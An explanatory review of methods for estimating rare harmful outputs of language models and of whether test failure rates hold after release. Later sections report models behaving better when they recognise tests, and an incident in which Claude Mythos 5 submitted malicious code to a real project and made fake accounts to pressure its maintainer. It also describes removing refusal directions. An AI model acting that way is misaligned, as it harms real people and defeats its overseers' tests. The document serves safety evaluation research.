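A harmful answer can be rare because few users send the request that causes it, or because the model seldom gives it even when they do. If $p(c)$ is the probability that a user sends request $c$, and $Q(c)$ is the chance that the model answers it harmfully, then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_c p(c)\,Q(c).$$

Suppose one model always gives a harmful answer to one request in a million and never to the others, while a second model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering any request harmfully. Their failure rates are the same. A tester who sent the first model the same ordinary request ten million times would see no failures, whereas ten million varied requests would produce about ten. With the second model, both tests would produce about ten. An attacker would prefer the first model, because a request that gets a harmful answer once will get one every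 time.

Real models have both kinds of rarity. When Angell and colleagues reworded prompts, a harmful answer that was very rare for one wording could be common for another.

### Searching for rare inputs

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied failures that come from unusual inputs. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and made each model always choose its most probable token, so that all the randomness came from the input. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as English words in no sensible order, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. For each of eight types of input, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for naive sampling to produce most of the targets even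 once.

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the input. One uses gradients to find the input tokens that raise the target's score, then samples those tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it misses targets that depend on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, and it did better on the larger models.

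The other two methods extrapolate, so they don't need to find any input that triggers the target output. The better of the two records the numbers in the network's last layer for ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. With 60,000 inputs, this gives 3.6 billion artificial cases. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

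Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, but it can't work if nobody can find a triggering input. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The experiment doesn't closely resemble real harm, since a developer could block a single dangerous token with a filter. The later methods hold the request fixed and estimate $Q(c)$, mostly for longer answers.

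### Why long answers make the weights unstable

If $p$ is the original model and $q$ is an altered one that fails more often, the importance weight of an answer $y$ with $L$ tokens is

$$w(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})}{q(y_\ell \mid y_{<\ell})},$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before token $\ell$. Small differences therefore multiply, as they do when a tester disturbs every step of an episode.

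Suppose the original model chooses between two equally likely words at every step, and the altered model picks the first one 60% of the time. Each choice multiplies the weight by 0.83 or 1.25. If these choices don't affect whether the answer is harmful, they add only noise. The average squared weight is about 59 after 100 words and about 208,000 after 300, and the number of samples has to grow by roughly the same factor. The average weight is still exactly 1, but a typical 300-word answer has a weight of about 1/420. Most estimates will therefore be far too low, and occasionally an answer with an enormous weight will make one far too high.

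Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two things a good proposal distribution has to do. Let $\mu$ be the true failure probability, $r$ the share of the altered model's answers that fail, and $N$ the number of samples. The squared relative error of the estimate $\hat\mu$ is on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

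The first term shrinks as failures become more common under the proposal. The $\chi^2$ in the second term measures how unevenly the proposal changes the probabilities of different failures, and it is zero if every failing answer becomes more likely by the same factor. If 30% of the altered model's answers fail and $\chi^2$ is zero, about 230 samples give a relative standard error of 10%, however rare the failure was originally. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the same precision takes about 3,200 samples.

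### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues build their altered model by changing what happens inside the original one:

1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction".
2. Partly remove that direction while the model writes, so that it refuses less often.
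3. At each token, mix the steered model's probabilities with the original ones.
4. After a set number of tokens, hand over to the original model to finish the answer.
5. Use the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the steering, the mixture and the moment of handover.

The handover stops the weights from multiplying further, because every later token contributes a factor of exactly 1. This helps most if the first few words largely settle whether the model refuses. The mixture gives less protection here than in Hesterberg's method, which mixes whole test cases. An equal mixture at every token caps each factor at 2, but 20 factors of 2 can still produce a weight of about a million.

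On five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. When Angell and colleagues measured how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, the method's advantage was also larger for rarer behaviour.

The experiment could check estimates only down to a rate of about one harmful answer in 10,000. A single harmful answer among 10,000 is compatible with any rate from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. For Phi-4 on one request, the method estimated a rate of five in a trillion, which is too small for the experiment to confirm.

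The high estimates are better supported. For each of 100 requests, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimate and sampled 100 answers from the unaltered model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the reworded requests, compared with 11% of the originals.

### Training the altered model

Yang and colleagues go further and retrain the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, repeats four steps 300 times:

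1. Draw 128 outputs from the current altered model.
2. Adjust its parameters to raise a stand-in score, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as failure becomes more likely.
3. Penalise the altered model for moving its next-token probabilities away from the original ones.
4. Strengthen this penalty if the importance weights become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.

They then stop training and draw fresh outputs for the estimate. Unlike the steering method, this one doesn't need initial examples of the failure.

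To check estimates as low as one in a billion, they used events whose true probability is easy to calculate. In most tests, GPT-2 or Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) wrote a short story, and the event was that a particular token $v$ appeared in it. The true probability is the average, over ordinary outputs, of

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbb{1}\{v \notin y_{<\ell}\}.$$

For each step of a story, this method takes the chance that the token first appears there, then adds up these chances. Every story contributes to the average, even if the token never appears in it. About a million stories were enough to estimate a probability of four in a billion to within about 1%.

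The table shows how many outputs are needed with GPT-2 to get an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. The last column compares the total compute, including training, with that of naive sampling.

| Event | Probability | Outputs, naive | Outputs, trained model | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 tokens | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
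| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.2 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in order, within 10 | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times dearer) |

For single-token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the overall saving in compute was more than 800-fold at all three story lengths tested. The saving was much smaller when the event required several tokens, partly because those events were less rare and could occur in more ways. For common events, training uses far more compute than it saves.

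Finding a stand-in score is a harder problem. The single-token tests used the average log probability of the target token, which is an almost ideal guide, but there is no equally convenient score for "the agent deletes important data". Yang and colleagues propose scoring a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, and their small experiment suggests that this can work. They trained a model to write one word more often, then used it to estimate the probability of events that also required other words or allowed alternatives to that word. The estimates got worse as the events became less closely tied to the word used in training. A stand-in score that leaves out one way of failing is more dangerous, because it creates the same blind spot as a bad predictor and training may make that kind of failure even rarer.

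### Reallocating effort among half-written answers

Another approach changes which answers the model completes, without changing the model itself. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, borrow a method from physics that resembles multilevel splitting.

Suppose a model has started 100 stories, each representing 1% of the total probability, and five seem to be turning toxic. The method separates these five from the 95 harmless ones. It draws 50 of the harmless stories, each now representing 1.9%, and copies the five suspicious ones until there are 50, each representing 0.1%. The model then continues all 100 stories, and the method regroups them a few tokens later. At the end, the estimate is the total probability of the toxic stories.

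Because every token comes from the original model, the estimate uses no product of ratios that could grow very large, and it is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. Well-chosen groups make it more precise. A toxicity score is not very informative early in a story, so Liu and colleagues first group the stories by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later.

For one story prompt, a model with 33 million parameters wrote something toxic about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best version shown gave only a small gain, equivalent to naive sampling with about twice as many samples. Grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than naive sampling.

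Liu and colleagues also report that their average estimate over 40 runs was within 4% of the true rate, compared with 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. The data can't show which method is more accurate, because the "true" rate is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, which makes it uncertain by about 28%, and the averages are uncertain by at least 25%.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests and list failure rates for three of them, ranging from 0.25% to 3.8%. Naive sampling already works reasonably well at these rates. For the disinformation request, which has a true failure rate of 2.6%, 1,024 naive samples would give a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, the same as their method achieved. Their method was more precise than naive sampling for the request with the lowest failure rate.

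The strongest reason to use this method is that a tester can reuse its samples after changing the definition of a failure. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that about 6.6 times as many stories counted as toxic. Their reused samples gave estimates that were off from the new rate by 1% to 14%. Samples from the steering method gave an estimate 58% too low, because that method had concentrated on stories that met the old definition.

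### Rewriting part of an answer at a time

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chain sampling. The program starts with a complete answer, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours answers with more extreme scores. Several chains run with different strengths of this preference, and a reweighting formula combines their results into probabilities for the original model. The paper applies the method to a story-writing model with 8 million parameters, to study unusually difficult text and unusually probable or improbable text. The method works for any score a program can compute, though none of the properties studied here is a harm.

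Yang and colleagues tried this sampler on five of their single-token events, using 128,000 stories per estimate. Its estimate was within 3% for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000, but about a third too low for one with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000, where Iterative Unalignment did no better. It never found the three rarer events, which had probabilities of 1.8 in a million or less. The sampler might have found more with stronger preferences, since the ones used made the two most common events only about 2 and 6 times as likely, and Yang and colleagues didn't tune them for each event.

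### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri avoid importance weights altogether. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, needs a second version of the model that complies with harmful requests. They took Qwen 3 4B and a copy from which someone had removed the refusal direction. At each token, the method blends the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

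$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{less safe}}.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the blend is the original model, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the less safe one. The tester measures how often the blend complies at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is fairly common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$. If the blend complied 30% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.7, the estimated rate for the original model would be three in a million.

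Pernice and Aranguri found that such lines fit well when compliance is below 50%, but there is no theoretical guarantee that they will. If the rate in this example fell 20-fold per step after 0.7 instead of tenfold, the estimate would be eight times too high, and extra samples at the measured points wouldn't correct the error. By contrast, importance sampling gives an estimate that is right on average but may be very noisy.

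Their test started with harmful requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row. They split these into two groups according to whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 tries, then checked how well each method's estimates separated the groups. Logit Path Extrapolation did as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and beat importance sampling.

The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the group that sometimes fails gets a higher estimate than one from the other group. It would be exactly the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The result is therefore useful for deciding which requests to investigate, but it doesn't show that the estimated rates are right. The importance sampling that the method beat was also a weak version, which drew every answer from the fully altered copy without the mixing, handover or tuning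 that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What the tester needs | Largest model tested | Rarest events checked | Reported gain over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input search (ARC) | Gradients and a formula for the inputs | 4 layers | 1 in a billion | More accurate, no single factor given |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Access to activations, examples of harmful requests | 14 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | 10–20 times fewer samples |
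| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Access to parameters, a stand-in score | 2.6 billion | About 1 in a billion | Over 800 times cheaper for very rare single tokens |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | A score for unfinished answers | 8 billion | About 1 in 100,000, on a 33-million-parameter model | About 2 times fewer samples |
| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | A less safe version, logits of both | 4 billion | About 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times fewer samples, for separating requests |

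The factors in the last column aren't comparable. A good method improves more on naive sampling when events are rarer, because naive sampling gets worse, so 800-fold at one in 10 million and 15-fold at one in 10,000 could come from equally good methods. The 800-fold figure also includes training, while the others count only samples. For harmful answers to realistic requests, the evidence that the estimated rates are right is strongest for the steering method. Iterative Unalignment has been checked at far lower probabilities, but on much simpler events.

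### Scoring the estimates

It isn't obvious how to score an estimate, even when the true probability is known. Yang and colleagues point out that mean squared relative error barely penalizes estimates that are too low. An estimate of zero scores 1, while one that is 100 times too high scores 9,801. They instead report the error, in factors of ten, that 95% of runs stay within. An estimate of zero then has infinite error, so a method that returns zero in more than 5% of runs gets no usable score.

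Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that handles zeros and lets the tester decide which errors matter more. For a true probability $\mu$ and an estimate $\hat\mu$, it is

$$B(\mu,\hat\mu) = \int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} \frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{a}}\,dt.$$

The penalty is zero when the estimate is exactly right and positive otherwise. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters who are unsure of the answer can't expect to lower their penalty by reporting anything other than their honest best estimate. The number $a$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error. This table ignores $\varepsilon$ and rescales the penalties so that they don't depend on how rare the event is.

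| $a$ | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 1.4 |

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. With $a = 2$ and $\varepsilon$ set to a thousandth of the true probability, an estimate of zero gets a penalty of about 993, which is very large but can still be averaged with other results.

The choice of $a$ can decide which method performs best. Parulekar and Liu compared the better of ARC's extrapolation methods with a new one that applies multilevel splitting to the activations. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. With heavy penalties for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Testers should therefore fix $a$ before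 they see the results, so that they can't choose a value that favors one method.

The new penalty also removes a flaw in ARC's comparison. ARC's penalty was infinite for estimates of zero, so the researchers first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A tester who doesn't know those probabilities can't make this adjustment. Calculating any such score still requires the true probabilities, so it can rank methods on test problems but can't show whether an estimate for a new failure is right.

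### When the judge makes mistakes

A program can check without error whether a story contains a given token, but judging whether an answer is harmful usually takes another language model. When failures are very rare, that model's errors can outnumber the real failures.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the judge catches every one but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Among a million answers, it will flag about 101, of which one is harmful, so the measured rate will be roughly 100 times too high. Collecting more answers will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

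Subtracting the expected false alarms isn't practical, because measuring the true rate to within 50% would require knowing the judge's false-alarm rate to within 0.5%. Estimating it that precisely takes about 40,000 false alarms, which means running the judge on about 400 million answers already known to be harmless. Having people read the 101 flagged answers is much easier. A second automatic judge could reduce that work if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

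Importance sampling changes how a judge's false alarms affect the estimate. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million, but half of an altered model's answers are harmful. Suppose also that all harmful answers have the same weight, as do all harmless ones. A harmful answer then has a weight of two in a million, and a harmless one has a weight of about 2. In a test of 1,000 answers, the judge has a 95% chance of flagging none of the 500 harmless ones, in which case the estimate is close to the true rate. But a single false alarm raises it to about 2,000 in a million. The tester can guard against this with little effort by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights.

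A real judge's mistakes probably cluster on borderline answers, such as a refusal that explains the danger in detail, and an altered model may produce more of those. Reading only the flagged answers won't reveal harmful ones that the judge misses. If the judge never flags a certain kind of harm, every method here will estimate its rate as zero. People would also need to read some unflagged answers, preferably from the altered model, where missed harms should be more common.

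### Leading models and agents

All of these checks used models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and none involved an agent taking several steps. A leading model's developer can see its activations and parameters, but outsiders usually can't. Pernice and Aranguri note that developers usually also have versions with less safety training. The version of Weighted Ensemble that uses only a score for unfinished answers needs no internal access, but the tester must be able to make the model continue a partly written answer.

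For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose multiplying the weights from each turn and having a simulated user write the replies. They haven't tested this, and the unstable weights would be a serious obstacle. An agent that makes 16 tool calls of 200 tokens each writes 3,200 tokens, compared with at most 50 in the tests of Iterative Unalignment.

As in the driving tests, a tester could keep the importance weights manageable by altering the model only at critical steps, such as a payment, though failures that begin at other steps would stay rare. Logit Path Extrapolation does not multiply weights and could treat a whole agent run as a single pass-or-fail test. However, the evidence so far for its straight-line trend comes from single answers by one model with 4 billion parameters.

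## Do failure rates measured in tests hold after release?

Even an accurate failure rate describes only how a model behaved in the test. After release, the model may answer a million times as many queries, users will word them differently, and some will be looking for weaknesses. The model may also have behaved well in the test because it recognised that it was being tested.

### Extrapolating to more queries

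Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be.

They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows a particular harmful behaviour. The single-query methods described earlier can estimate this probability even when a test with one answer per query shows no failures.

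The queries most likely to elicit a harmful answer often account for most of the risk. Suppose 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and one query has a 50% chance. If the model answers each query once, that one query accounts for 99.8% of the expected harmful answers. A larger set of queries will probably include one that is even more likely to elicit a harmful answer.

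To forecast this rise, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for more dangerous queries. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls in a nearly straight line at high scores:

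$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \quad a < 0.$$

The score that only one query in $n$ exceeds is the one where $S = 1/n$. Solving for it, and converting back to a probability, gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then apply the formula to a larger $n$. $Q_p(n)$ is the forecast for the most dangerous of $n$ queries.

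In an invented example, a test of 1,000 queries gives a one-in-100 level of one in a million and a one-in-1,000 level of one in 1,000. The logarithm of the probability halves from the first level to the second, and under the formula it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
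| 10,000 (forecast) | 3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 18% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 42% |

If the tester had recorded only one answer per query, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of that model. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

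The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A log-normal fit, which uses all the scores instead of the ten highest, was too low in 72% of cases. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

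A smaller experiment measured something closer to real harm. Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word from the instructions. Three times out of four, they correctly forecast when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, and the test queries came from the same source as the later queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion is an increase of six orders of magnitude. The forecasts also can't reflect a type of query that is missing from the test.

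### New queries and repeated answers

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast using their estimates for whole answers instead of one fixed sentence. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed $\tau$, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. Angell and colleagues had 7,725 queries, 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They measured $F$ on a random 30% of the queries and used it to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were close.

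However, almost all of these "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests that had already appeared in the first group, since the chance that all 25 rewordings of a request landed in the second group is about one in 7,500. The second group was also only a little over twice as large as the first. The result is good evidence that forecasts hold for new wordings of known requests, but it doesn't test them on new requests.

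Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many answers a model will give to one prompt before the first unsafe one. If each answer has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe answer comes after 1,000 tries on average, but there is a 10% chance that it comes within the first 105. They therefore calculate a cautious lower bound for each prompt:

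1. Train a model to predict from the prompt how many answers it will take.
2. Take a separate set of prompts, sample a limited number of answers to each, and check how often an unsafe answer arrives sooner than predicted.
3. Give extra weight to prompts that were unlikely to receive enough samples for this check.
4. Adjust the predictions until they are too high for no more than a chosen share of prompts, such as 10%.

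A developer can then get a bound for a new prompt without sampling any answers. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guaranteed success rate is lower than the chosen 90% by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{N}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts used for the check, $\gamma$ is the largest weight, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the whole calibration goes wrong. With 10,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and $\delta = 5\%$, this comes to 25 percentage points, so the guarantee covers only 65% of prompts. The bounds may do much better in practice, because the formula allows for the worst case.

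Like the safety margins for Atari games, a bound that holds 90% of the time could still fail for every prompt of a rare and dangerous type. The guarantee also requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### The same request in other words

That requirement is hard to meet because small changes in wording can have very large effects. Angell and colleagues had harmful requests reworded, without trying to get around the safety training, and this affected other models as well as Phi-4. For two of those other models, this table compares the original wording with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings.

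| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spread xenophobic attitudes | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

These are the extremes of 25 attempts, so a typical rewording changes the probability less. Some rewordings also change the meaning slightly. In Qwen's most harmful version of the first request, "feel inferior" became "degrade". But one bad wording can dominate the average. If users chose each of the 25 wordings of the xenophobia request equally often, Llama would answer harmfully at least 1.1% of the time, over 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

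A benchmark with one wording per request can give a precise failure rate that is far from the rate users will encounter. Testing several wordings of each request helps if they resemble what users write.

### Attackers who change their queries

Jones and colleagues treat the queries after release as random draws from the same source as the test queries. This assumption fails when an attacker reads each refusal and revises the request. In the example above, a random choice among 25 wordings picks the most harmful one 4% of the time, but an attacker who has found it can use it every time. The same model's failure rate can then be up to 25 times as high as in the test.

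Attackers can also try queries unlike any in the test, such as requests in another language or spread over several turns. A line fitted to the test's ten highest scores provides no information about such queries. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt and left changes in the queries to later work.

The guarantee from Davidov and colleagues is more flexible because each answer can depend on earlier ones. A developer could calibrate the bound with a simulated attacker who keeps revising the prompt. The bound would then cover attackers who revise in the same way, but not those who invent a better method after release.

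### Why staged emergencies look like tests

Testers have to stage dangerous situations because real ones are rare, but an agent can recognize a test from that rarity alone. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs are tests, and an opportunity to do serious harm arises in half of the tests but in only one real run in 100,000. About 99.8% of the runs with such an opportunity are then tests, however realistic the staging is. Any method that makes dangerous situations more common in tests than in use, including importance sampling, has this side effect.

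Some evidence suggests that models respond to such clues. Extreme scenarios were among the main cases where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview clearly voiced suspicion, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings.

Recognition distorts the measured rate only if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose it fails in a share $f$ of the dangerous situations that it takes to be real, and never fails in those that it takes for tests. If it suspects a share $r$ of staged situations and a share $m$ of real ones, then

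$$\text{measured rate} = (1-r)f, \qquad \text{real rate} = (1-m)f.$$

With $r = 90\%$ and $m = 0$, the measured rate is a tenth of the real one, and running more tests won't reveal the error. If the model is equally suspicious in tests and after release, the two rates are the same. More generally, any failure rate measured from a system's ordinary behaviour would be unreliable if the system chose rare moments to misbehave.

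### How often models recognise tests

Counting how often a model says it is being tested can miss most of the cases in which it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy research group IAPS, cites results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

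In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. They reported that many of these properties are weakening in new models, some faster than they had expected.

Anthropic looks for signs that its models recognize tests in their internal states as well as in what they write. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 got a high score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse,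 or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured failure rate.

Telling a model that it is being tested can show how much that belief changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also understate the effect, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test in some runs without the added line.

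Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a similar pattern in a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). Removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Both results suggest that tests underestimate how often such models misbehave in use.

A test could also overestimate the danger if the model thinks the people in the scenario are simulated, because it might attack them expecting no real harm. An incident in July 2026 gave AISI a chance to examine this explanation.

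### Replaying a real incident

UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

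During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". To find out whether this belief explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access:

1. They stopped the original run just before the model submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as long-running agents do when they run out of room for text.
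2. They edited the summary in up to 16 places to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a program that simulated the results of its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16 edits the model still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

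Correcting the model's belief changed its answers but not its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model accepts whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. In its answers, Mythos 5 gave many invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was real. Their explanation is tentative because they had no access to the details of the model's training.

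The replay is strong evidence that this attack was not a harmless misunderstanding. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do outside a test, because the replay was also a simulation and the model may have doubted the edits. Every replay started from a state in which the model was about to attack, so the 100% applies only to that state. To get an overall failure rate, a tester would have to multiply it by how often the model reaches that state.

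A model's answers can differ from its actions, which is a problem for tests that rely on questions. Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. Jones and colleagues forecast power-seeking and similar behaviour from multiple-choice answers, with an average error of only 0.05 in the highest probability. They warn that such answers might not match a model's behaviour on open-ended tasks, and the replay is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

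### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped short, they recorded the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
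|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reliable than the other one. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier.

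The failure rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't determine how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

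Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so looking only at runs where a newer model voiced no suspicion wouldn't settle the question. A better experiment would be to weaken one model's ability to recognise tests and check whether attacks return.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is also hard to interpret because the model wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because the victim did not seem real, in which case the rate could be lower in real use, although the attacks still broke its instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, partly because some models write that they are in a simulation even in real use.

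### Tests built from real usage

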